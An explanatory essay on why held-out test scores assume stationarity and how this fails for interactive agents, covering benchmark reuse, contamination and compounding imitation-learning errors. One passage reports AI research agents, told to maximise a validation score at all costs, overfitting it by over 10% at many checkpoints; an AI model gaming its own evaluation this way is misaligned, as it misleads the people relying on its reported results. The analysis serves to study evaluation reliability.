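# The stationarity assumption in supervised-learning evaluation and why it fails for interactive systems

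## What a held-out test is and what stationarity means

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. To test the trained program (the model), its makers hold some of the examples out of training, run the model once on each of them, grade each output separately and average the grades. People use that average to predict how well the model will work in use. If it gets 97% of the held-out cases right, they expect it to get about 97% right in use. This prediction depends on the stationarity assumption, which is that the different kinds of case turn up in use with the same probabilities as in training and in the test.

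Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, find many of the principles of held-out testing in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition by Bill Highleyman, who mailed his dataset to other researchers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, made held-out testing the norm in AI in the late 1980s, when its staff needed a way to tell whether the projects they funded were making progress. The assumption behind it is much older. Jacob Bernoulli relied on it to state his law of large numbers, and Leibniz objected in letters to him that causes, and therefore probabilities, do not stay constant. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recounts the exchange, grants that the assumption is very limited, and remains unsure whether it is a good starting point.

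### Training, holding out and scoring a spam filter

Suppose a firm has 10,000 old emails, and someone has labelled each one spam or legitimate. Its engineers shuffle the emails, set 2,000 aside and train a filter on the other 8,000, which means adjusting the filter's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Then they run the filter once on each of the 2,000 and count the mistakes.

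Counting the filter's mistakes on the 8,000 training emails would be nearly meaningless. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with the nearest neighbour method, which here would give a new email the label of the most similar training email. Such a filter makes no mistakes on its own training emails, because the email most similar to each one is itself. Held-out emails aren't used in training, so replacing one with an email that arrives from the same source next week would leave the filter unchanged. On average, the filter should therefore do no better on the held-out email than on the new one. This no longer holds if the engineers choose among filters by their test scores, because the chosen filter then depends on the test emails. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a sample reused in this way as no longer fresh.

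The loss is the penalty for a single output. In its simplest form it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but nothing forces all mistakes to cost the same. Seldin's example is a fire alarm: a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, a false alarm costs 2,000 for the fire brigade. (A filter that bins an invoice likewise does more harm than one that lets an advert through.) The risk, or expected loss, is the average loss the model would run up over an endless supply of cases from some data distribution P, meaning the probabilities with which different pairs of input and correct output turn up. The test score is the average loss on the n held-out cases actually at hand. For a model f, a loss ℓ, inputs x and correct outputs y:

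$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big] \qquad\qquad \hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

With the simple loss, the accuracy figure that people usually quote is one minus the test score.

The subscript P is easy to skip over. Take a filter that misses 5% of spam and wrongly bins 1% of legitimate mail. Where half the mail is spam, its risk is 3%. Move the same filter, untouched, to an office where four-fifths of the mail is spam and the risk is 4.2%; where spam makes up a tenth, it is 1.4%. So a model has no risk of its own, only a risk under a distribution, and the gap between a test score and the risk in use splits into two parts:

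$$\hat R(f) - R_{\text{use}}(f) = \big[\hat R(f) - R_{\text{test}}(f)\big] + \big[R_{\text{test}}(f) - R_{\text{use}}(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows, at a rate given by standard error bounds. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient to keep it small: the test data had no influence on the model, the test cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. More data does not shrink the second bracket, because even a million test emails from the wrong distribution would only give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

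### Four conditions that people run together

Machine learning papers usually abbreviate their assumptions as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Readers often take the term to cover two conditions beyond the two it names.

Identical distribution means that every case in a sample comes from the same distribution. Independence means that one case gives no information about another. Stationarity here means that the distribution stays the same over time, from training through testing to use. Probability theorists often use the word more strictly, to mean that any run of consecutive cases has the same joint distribution no matter when the run starts. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the same cases is equally likely.

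In the table, stationarity concerns the stretch from the test to use, and the other three conditions concern the cases inside the test set.

| Example | Identical distribution | Independence | Stationarity | Exchangeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots 1–500 of the test hold office mail and slots 501–1,000 student mail; neither kind changes over the years | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| A coin toss picks one of two unchanging mailboxes, one full of spam and one nearly clean, and every case comes from it | holds | fails | holds | holds |
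| The test is a random draw from March's mail; by October spammers have changed their wording | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| The test is an unshuffled run of mail in which spam comes in bursts, at a constant long-run rate | holds | fails | holds | fails |

Of these conditions, only independence and stationarity can fail while the others hold. If exchangeability fails, either independence or identical distribution must fail too, because cases that are independent and share a distribution are always exchangeable. Shafer and Vovk (2007) show this in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*. The probability of a sequence of such cases is a product of factors, and reordering the factors does not change the product. If identical distribution fails, exchangeability must also fail, because exchangeable cases always share a distribution, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical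 Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

In the mailbox example, looking at individual emails doesn't reveal the problem. Shafer and Vovk give a version with two coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands tails nine times in ten. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. Each toss on its own is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the order of the tosses is irrelevant. Yet the probability of two heads is 0.41, when it would be 0.25 if the tosses were independent. Similarly, a tester can use a thousand emails from one mailbox to measure the filter's performance on that mailbox accurately, but will learn little about its performance on mailboxes in general. Hutter (2022), in *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables*, raises a related worry about data scraped from the internet, which contains many duplicates. Shuffling makes such data exchangeable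 but doesn't make the copies independent, and a test set full of them can be misleading.

Shuffling can also hide a failure of stationarity. If the engineers shuffle three years of email before splitting it, the training and test sets match by construction because both span the whole period, so the test won't reveal any drift over those years. Seldin advises shuffling unless the order carries information worth keeping, as with product reviews sorted by date, where one may prefer to train on the earlier reviews and test on the later ones. Splitting by date at least shows how well the model performs after some time has passed.

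### Two matches

Training data has to match test data for what the model learned to carry over, and test data has to match the data the model will receive in use for the test score to forecast its performance there. These are separate requirements, though people tend to describe both as "the test distribution being right". Only the second is needed for the score to work as a forecast. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out in a footnote that a model need not have been trained for the problem on which it is evaluated.

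Suppose the firm buys a filter trained on American university mail from 2010 and tests it on a random sample of its own mail from last week. The filter will probably do badly, but its score will be accurate, and the firm can rely on that score as long as its mail stays the way it was last week. Suppose instead that the filter's makers split their 2010 archive at random, trained on one part and got 99% on the other. The training and test distributions match, and every textbook condition on the sample holds, but the 99% gives the firm no grounds to expect any particular score on its own mail. For evaluation, the test distribution has to match the one in use, whether or not the training distribution does. A difference between the distribution in training or testing and the one in use is called distribution shift.

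### A car that chooses its own next picture

An agent is a system that acts and then has to respond to the results. One example is a car that uses a camera to steer within its lane. Its policy, written π, is the rule that maps a camera image to a steering command. One drive produces a trajectory, the alternating sequence of images and commands. The number of steps is the horizon, T. A ten-minute drive at ten images a second has a horizon of 6,000.

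The image at step t+1 depends on the command at step t. At 72 kilometres an hour, a car that points one degree off the direction of the lane slides about 35 centimetres sideways every second. With 85 centimetres to spare on each side, it reaches the line in roughly two and a half seconds, and on the way there the camera takes some two dozen pictures of a road seen from an increasingly odd position. A better policy would never have seen those pictures. Each policy therefore has its own induced distribution, the distribution of situations that arises when that policy does the driving:

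$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi) \qquad\qquad R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

The filter's risk depends on the model f only through the loss, because the distribution P does not depend on f. The car's risk also depends on the policy through the distribution, because the policy's commands help determine which situations the car encounters. Two policies will therefore face different distributions even if the road, the weather and the laws of motion stay the same.

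This gives two ways to test the car. In open-loop evaluation, the tester plays back images from a careful human's drive, runs the policy on each one, and compares its command with what the human did. The recorded car stays in the middle of the lane whatever the policy outputs. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy steers the car, on a road or in a simulator, and the tester scores where the car ends up. A held-out test set is inherently open-loop. How much the difference between the two tests matters depends on whether small steering errors stay small or compound along the trajectory.

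For the spam filter the difference hardly arises. Whoever wrote email 401 did so without knowing what the filter did with email 400. (Hardly is not never: a reader who answers a scam that slipped through can expect more of them.)

Many systems built on language models are more like the car. A web agent's click determines the next page, and a coding agent's edit determines the next error message. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) call a setting interactive when what the system encounters next depends at least partly on its earlier behaviour and that dependence matters for judging it. A single tool call can meet this definition if its result changes what the system has to deal with afterwards. A dialogue in which the tester has fixed every later question in advance does not, however many turns it has, because it is a test set presented in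 sequence.

### Where the mismatch comes from

A model can perform differently in use than in testing because the world changes independently of the model. The data distribution can be written as P(x)P(y|x), the probability of an input times the probability of the correct output given that input, and either factor can change. If the firm opens an office in Lisbon, Portuguese emails start to arrive, which changes P(x) but not what makes an email spam. If the firm then moves its accounts to a new bank, messages from that bank that used to be junk are now wanted. This changes P(y|x), because the same input now has a different correct output, and the old labels are wrong. Either kind of drift breaks exchangeability between old and new cases. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common when people deploy predictive models.

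A second source is the agent's own choice of inputs, as with the car. Even without drift in how the world responds to actions, a flawless sample of someone else's driving still comes from the wrong distribution.

Third, others respond to the agent, and then the rule itself changes. Seldin's example is a model that predicts congestion on a network link. Once operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, the predictions no longer hold. The spam filter has the same problem, because spammers who notice that their messages are being blocked will rewrite them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) formalise the distinction in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Let P(s′|s,a) be the probability that situation s′ follows when the agent takes action a in situation s. Standard theory treats this probability as fixed, but after deployment it can become P_π(s′|s,a), which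 depends on the policy π that people have adapted to. They identify three kinds of responder: people (students who reorganise their studying around an AI tutor), institutions (recruiters and applicants who adjust to automated screening) and other algorithms (pricing programs that learn against one another). Theirs is a position paper, and these cases illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how large the effect usually is.

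The fourth source is memory. One-shot scoring gives the model each case once and usually resets it between cases. An assistant that keeps notes on its user, or a coding agent that writes down what worked, is a slightly different system by its fortieth task, and its performance on that task may depend on which thirty-nine came before. The order of cases can then affect the results even if the tasks are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Xuan and colleagues consider evaluations that combine memory with tools, users and changing environments comparatively underexplored.

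Some researchers would still rely mainly on a fixed test set, because it is inexpensive, repeatable and comparable across models, and would address any mismatch with deployment by choosing better test cases. Others hold that an agent's score is meaningful only if it comes from situations that the agent's own actions produced. Still others argue that deployment changes the people and systems the agent interacts with, so even a fully interactive test done before release samples conditions that the release will change.

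## The case for scoring on a fixed test set

The argument for a fixed test set starts from a theorem. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far the average of independent measurements is likely to land from its expected value. For a model f that a tester scores once on each of n independent cases, with losses between 0 and 1, it is:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R_P(f)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

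The left side is the probability that the score on a randomly drawn test set differs from the true risk by t or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives √(ln 40 / 2n), a margin that holds for 95% of test sets. With 1,000 cases the margin is about 4.3 percentage points either way. With 10,000 it is about 1.4, so ten times as many cases make the score only about three times as precise.

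Nothing in the formula describes the model. It could be a ten-line rule or a network with a trillion parameters, and its training data could be irrelevant to the task. Once the model is fixed, each test case yields one number, its loss, and the bound concerns only those numbers. The proof is short. For any positive λ:

$$\Pr\big(\hat R-R\ge t\big)\le e^{-\lambda nt}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\ell_i-R)}\big]\le e^{-\lambda nt+n\lambda^2/8}$$

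The product on the left uses independence, because the expectation of a product of independent factors equals the product of their expectations. The λ²/8 comes from the losses lying between 0 and 1. Choosing λ = 4t minimizes the right side, giving e^(−2nt²), and allowing for deviations in the other direction doubles the bound.

The bound is also conservative, because it has to cover the worst case, a model that is right about half the time. For a filter that classifies 97% of 1,000 emails correctly, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about one percentage point.

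### Taking the premises away

Suppose the 1,000 cases are 50 recorded drives of 20 steps each, and the steps within a drive are so alike that the model gets all 20 right or all 20 wrong. The tester has only 50 independent results, and the margin is about 19 points. Weaker correlation widens the margin less, but a tester who doesn't know how strong the correlation is can safely assume only 50 independent results.

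Even independent cases are often scarce. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of programming tasks from real software projects, includes results on 60 tasks per programming language. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36% of the Python tasks, with a 95% interval from 24% to 48%. On the Go tasks, seven models scored between 9% and 17%, and all seven intervals overlap.

If losses run from 0 to B instead of 0 to 1, the margin is B times as wide. For the fire alarm, with a house worth 3,000,000 kroner at stake, 1,000 cases determine the average loss only to within about 129,000 kroner. That is too imprecise to help decide whether to accept false alarms that cost 2,000 kroner each.

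Then there is the premise that the test cases had no say in which model gets tested. If the engineers choose a model by its score on the test set, the bound for a single model no longer applies to it. How much they lose depends on how they choose. Suppose they build k models before looking at any test score. The probability that at least one of the k scores misses by t is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so the margin becomes:

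$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure, which was set to 0.05 above. With 10,000 cases, the margin rises from 1.4 percentage points for one model to 2.3 for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) finds little cause for concern in this situation because machine learning test sets usually hold at least ten thousand cases.

Test scores overstate accuracy much more when developers use them to build the next model. Suppose 1,000 spam filters each flip a coin to classify every email in a test set of 1,000, half of them spam. Each filter has a true accuracy of 50%, and the luckiest will score about 55% on the test. A developer who sees all the scores then reverses the answers of every filter that scored below half and combines all 1,000 filters by majority vote. Each adjusted filter agrees with the test labels only about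 1.3 points more often than chance, but the vote adds up these small advantages and scores about 79% on the test, while still getting 50% on new mail. The formula for k models doesn't cover this case, because the developer built the winning model from the test results instead of choosing it from a list drawn up beforehand. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) devised a method for reusing a held-out set safely under this kind of feedback.

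The last premise is that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle in use. If the mail changes after the test, the inequality is guaranteed only for the old mail.

### A decade of reuse

By this reasoning, the best-known image benchmarks should have become unreliable. Researchers worked intensively on ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes) and CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten) for almost a decade, and they commonly tuned their models on the same images they reported scores on. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, with two graduate students on their team replacing CIFAR-10's paid student labellers. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14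 on ImageNet. Their earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had found drops of 4 to 10 points.

The drop has three possible sources. In the notation used so far:

$$\hat R_{\text{old}}-\hat R_{\text{new}}=\big[\hat R_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}\big]+\big[R_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{new}}\big]+\big[R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{new}}\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of tuning on the old test images, plus sampling error. The middle bracket is any real difference between the old and new distributions. The last is sampling error in the new set, which no existing model had influenced. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, that error is at most about one percentage point.

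Recht and colleagues compared many models to distinguish the effects of tuning from those of a change in distribution. If years of tuning had produced the later gains, the later models should have lost the most accuracy on new pictures, but they lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Across models, each extra percentage point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The models' ranking barely changed, though ImageNet's top model fell to third. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures in their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

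This supports using a benchmark to choose between models, but it casts doubt on using the score as a forecast. A team that expected 83% would have got 72% on photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period and labelled under the same instructions.

Kaggle competitions provided further reassurance about fixed test sets. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard, while the organisers keep separate cases for the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined over a hundred competitions and found that public standing predicted final standing very well. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, reports that the result greatly surprised its own writers.

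The argument from slopes has a gap, because tuning could have raised every model's score by the same amount without changing the slope. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this effect directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, each time picking one set of training settings by its score on separate validation data and another by its score on the test set. Tuning on the test set raised all scores fairly evenly, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on one of the language tasks. The CIFAR-10 gain is far too small to explain the drop on new pictures, although trying thirty random settings per run is milder than a decade of tuning. Only 2 of 40 models changed places with a neighbour when all were tuned on the test set, but 18 of 40 overtook at least one rival when each was the only one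 tuned that way.

Blum and Hardt's work suggests one explanation for why reuse did so little harm. Researchers mostly respond to clear improvements on the current record and ignore other results, so they learn little about the test cases. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea with AI agents that do machine learning research. An agent searched for good models using a validation set. A second program condensed the agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (word fragments), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data alone. Across eight datasets, the 32-token prompts were largely sufficient. Whatever the first agent had learnt from the validation set therefore fitted into a very short message, so the formula for k models applies again, with k the number of possible messages.

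Bertran and colleagues also told agents only whether each model beat the best so far. That one bit of feedback worked as well as full scores or better. With 5,000 validation cases and at most 50 submissions, the guaranteed margin was 2.4 points for the first record-setter and 4.7 for the seventh. But when agents had direct access to the validation data and orders to maximise the score at all costs, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt.

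### What language models changed

Language-model leaderboards often report many scores per model, such as mathematics, coding, safety and cost. That weakens Blum and Hardt's explanation, since a model can set a record on some weighting of the scores without being best overall. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, when the number of criteria is fixed, the test set size needed in the worst case to track the best of k adaptively chosen models grows only with the logarithm of k. Once the number of criteria reaches roughly log k, the size needed is on the order of √k.

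They then attacked four real benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote trick, submitting thousands of rules that randomly assigned each question to one of two language models. They counted a false winner when an entry ranked first on the reused cases but not on held-out ones. On HELM Lite, a multi-task benchmark, an attacker who saw only new records in the overall average produced a false winner in under 1% of trials. The rate was 99% when the attacker saw the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had dominated. Nobody knows how often false winners arise in ordinary development, and an attack designed to produce them is little evidence of that.

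A bigger change is that test questions get into the training data, because models learn from text scraped off the internet, which includes benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, found 27.7% of the entries of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, in one public training corpus. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that including even one copy of a mathematics test set in the training data lowered small models' error below the minimum that standard scaling laws predict for unlimited computing power on clean data.

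For a while, the damage seemed limited. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on the popular GSM8k problems with scores on a newly written equivalent. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions. Much as with images, scores fell significantly but the ranking stayed fairly stable.

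Leaks distort rankings more than tuning does because they help only some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which are language models before their final training as assistants. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a programming problem from the HumanEval test and then, unprompted, wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. This method extracted 96% of HumanEval from ERNIE, compared with 9% from a DeepSeek model. Marking every leaked item wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. The model could presumably have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them, so its real standing is somewhere in between.

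Benchmarks for coding agents have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. And in an audit of 138 tasks that an older model had often failed, 59% had faulty tests or descriptions. Adding more tasks from the same source would fix neither problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In a follow-up, it reported that success rates on that benchmark had risen from 23% to 80% in eight months, after which it investigated that benchmark too.

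Even without leaks, language-model benchmarks that test much the same skill can rank models differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose giving every model the same training on a benchmark's kind of task before scoring it. When they did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, rankings on one benchmark carried over well to others. The method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) has a similar effect but needs no training examples. *Leaderboard Incentives* adds an argument from incentives by modeling a leaderboard as a game between developers. Current benchmarks give this game no stable outcome, but the paper proves that, under mild conditions, tuning all models before the test gives it a single stable outcome in which the ranking follows underlying quality.

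However, this measures what a model could do after practice, and someone who buys the model and uses it unchanged gets the unpractised version.

### Better cases

Defenders of fixed test sets mostly concede the problems and propose to choose the cases more carefully, partly through routine precautions. OpenAI wants tasks that experts write privately. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with a public leaderboard, keeps its questions secret, which makes its results somewhat harder to reproduce. SWE-rebench V2 collects tasks in bulk from dated software issues, so testers can favor those written after a model's training ended.

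When a test set is replaced frequently, a score from March and a score from October no longer refer to the same cases. Making the questions harder as models improve can also stall progress. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that this can happen after a few rounds when testers alternate between training a model and collecting cases it fails on.

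Drawing cases from many sources addresses distribution shift more directly, provided the tester reports results for each source separately. An office that knows its own mix of spam and legitimate mail can calculate a filter's risk from its error rates on each. Reweighting recorded data extends the idea to finer differences. But splitting 1,000 cases among ten sources leaves 100 for each, with a margin of error of almost 14 points.

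Even when a fixed test set doesn't sample a shift in advance, scores on it can still be useful because they often predict scores on the shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested thousands of image models on both the distribution they were trained on and a different one. When they plotted one score against the other, with a standard rescaling of both axes, the points usually fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10 and one of its replicas, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models. For satellite photographs, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, it accounted for 98%, even though the score was accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data usually just moved it along the line.

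If that holds, a tester can pick the best model on the old distribution and expect it to be about the best on the new one. But the line usually isn't the diagonal, so to predict how well the chosen model will do, the tester has to score at least a few models on correctly labeled data from the new distribution, enough to locate the line.

A model's accuracy on familiar data doesn't always predict its accuracy on new data. On microscope images of breast tissue, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital where the staining and imaging differed. For models trained from scratch on wildlife photographs, a linear fit to accuracy on familiar cameras explained only 54% of the variation in accuracy on new cameras.

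*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often two models give the same answer, which requires no correct labels. Where accuracy on the two distributions was linearly correlated, agreement was too, and on the tissue and wildlife datasets neither was. So a tester can at least find out, without labeling new data, when to distrust the correlation in accuracy.

The relation can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which models that did better on the familiar distribution did worse on the new one. They point out that researchers could miss this because many select models by accuracy on the familiar distribution, and so discard the ones that would have revealed it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with nuisance features,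 parts of the input that have no bearing on the right answer, can be enough to produce the reversal. Both conditions are common in data that nobody has cleaned by hand, so a tester shouldn't assume that the straight-line relation always holds.

### What critics grant

Xuan and colleagues want a new discipline of interactive testing, but they write that fixed test sets were not a mistake. They credit them with making results comparable, repeatable and easy to aggregate, and they don't want every evaluation turned into an expensive simulation. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the usual complaints that fixed test sets narrow research goals, invite gaming, reward models that exploit quirks of the data, and often transfer poorly to the real world.

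Scoring systems on the same examples makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose two filters get 90% and 92% on the same 1,000 emails. With a margin of error of just under 2 points on each score, the difference could easily be chance. But because the filters saw identical emails, the tester can set aside every email that both got right or both got wrong. If 30 remain and the second filter was right on 25 of them, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 3,000 tries. Testers can't make this comparison between two agents whose actions lead them into different situations.

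Another laboratory can run the same fixed test set and check the reported score, at least if the tester resets the model between cases. The results are also easy to combine because each case yields one number, and those numbers can be averaged. A long interaction has no such obvious number, so someone has to decide whether a coding agent that broke a file and repaired it did better or worse than one that never finished.

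All these repairs keep the premise that the tester fixes the cases before the model acts. In each of Miller and colleagues' comparisons, every model was tested on the same second set of pictures, which is why one line could describe them all. Two lane-keeping policies share no second set, because each induces its own distribution. Even if a tester gathered a million independently drawn road images from forty cities, all from last week, kept them secret and labeled them perfectly, Hoeffding's margin of 0.14 points would still apply only to roads as careful humans drove them.

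## The case for testing an agent on situations its own actions produce

The simplest way to teach a car to keep to its lane is behavior cloning. A camera records the road while someone drives, and engineers use supervised learning to train a policy to output the driver's steering command for each image. Dean Pomerleau did this in the late 1980s with Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle and a small neural network. The recordings look like any other labeled dataset, so engineers can hold some out and score the policy on them as they would a spam filter.

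*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a cloned policy that steered a kart in a video game. The policy drove off the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this. Its error on held-out pictures was close to its error on the training pictures, which rules out overfitting, and even a simple linear policy was capable of steering the kart.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) explain that the i.i.d. assumption fails because the policy's own commands help determine the images it receives, and they work out how much worse the policy can perform as a result.

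### From ε to T²ε

Let C_π(s) be the expected cost, between 0 and 1, of what policy π does in situation s. Over a run of T steps the policy's total cost is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_\pi}\big[C_\pi(s)\big]=T\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[C_\pi(s)\big]$$

where d_π is the policy's induced distribution and d_π^t is its counterpart for step t alone. Engineers who clone an expert π* work with a different distribution. They choose the policy that disagrees least with the expert on the expert's own situations, and they score it there too:

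$$\epsilon=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. The theorem limits how much a policy with held-out error ε can cost in use:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

We can see why by comparing the expert's drive with the policy's in two copies of the same world, with the same start and the same random events, such as gusts of wind. The drives are identical until the policy first picks a different action, so the first disagreement happens in a situation the expert also met. The policy's error rates at the individual steps of the expert's drive average ε. Over T steps they add up to Tε, so the chance of at least one disagreement is at most Tε. If the policy never disagrees, its total cost equals the expert's. If it does, its total cost can exceed the expert's by at most T, since the cost of each step is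 at most 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

The held-out pictures contain no evidence of how well the policy drives once it has left the expert's path, so the proof assumes the worst case.

### A hundred labels in a row

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) includes a footnote with an example from the computer scientist Matti Kääriäinen. A model has to output a sequence of T yes-or-no labels, and it predicts each one from the current input and the previous label. The inputs could be a log of presses on a light switch, where the model has to state after every entry whether the lamp is on. In the held-out test, the model receives the correct previous label and makes an average of one mistake per 100 steps, so ε = 0.01.

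In use, nobody supplies the correct previous label, and the model has to rely on its own last answer. After one slip it has the lamp on when it is off. It then processes every further press correctly and gives the wrong answer each time, until a second slip happens to put it right. The answer at step t is therefore wrong exactly when the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability ½(1 − (1 − 2ε)^t). That is 1% at the first step, 9% at the tenth and 43% at the hundredth. Adding up all the steps gives the footnote's formula:

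$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 this is 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 28.7 mistakes. The bound allows 100.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has probability ε of making an error at each step and never recovers from its first error. The table compares this agent with the lamp example, using ε = 0.01 throughout.

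| Steps | Mistakes one would expect from the held-out score | Lamp example | Lost after the first error | Most the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 901 | 1,000 |

In the last row, T²ε is 10,000, but a run of 1,000 steps can contain at most 1,000 mistakes. In a comment under the blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, Kääriäinen explains why the lamp numbers level off. For short sequences, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T²ε/2. In long ones, the slips start to cancel out, and the model ends up wrong about half the time.

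An agent with a held-out error of 1 in 100 can make 100 mistakes in 100 steps. This can happen if it always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right in the expert's situations. In use, after that first mistake, it may never meet a situation it handles well.

All of this concerns the worst case, and later theory is mixed. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable even for a learner that may consult the expert while it learns. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reopen the question of whether cloning is inherently worse.

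### What one wrong action costs

Ross and colleagues also prove a companion result, in which ε is the policy's rate of disagreement with the expert in situations the policy itself reached:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon \qquad\text{where}\qquad \epsilon=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The new quantity u is the greatest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares a series of drives, the first done entirely by the expert. In the second, the policy takes one step before the expert takes over, in the third it takes two, and so on until the policy does the whole drive. Any two adjacent drives differ only in who chooses one action, and in both the policy does all the driving before it. If the policy's action matches the expert's, the two drives cost the same; otherwise the later drive costs at most u more.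 The chances of a mismatch add up to Tε over the run, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

Measuring ε this way lets the tester discover an agent's errors before release, though it doesn't make the agent any better. In the lamp example, the error rate on the model's own situations is 28.7%, not 1%. Multiplying that rate by 100 steps gives the true total of 28.7 mistakes (u is 1 here because an expert who took over would answer correctly from then on).

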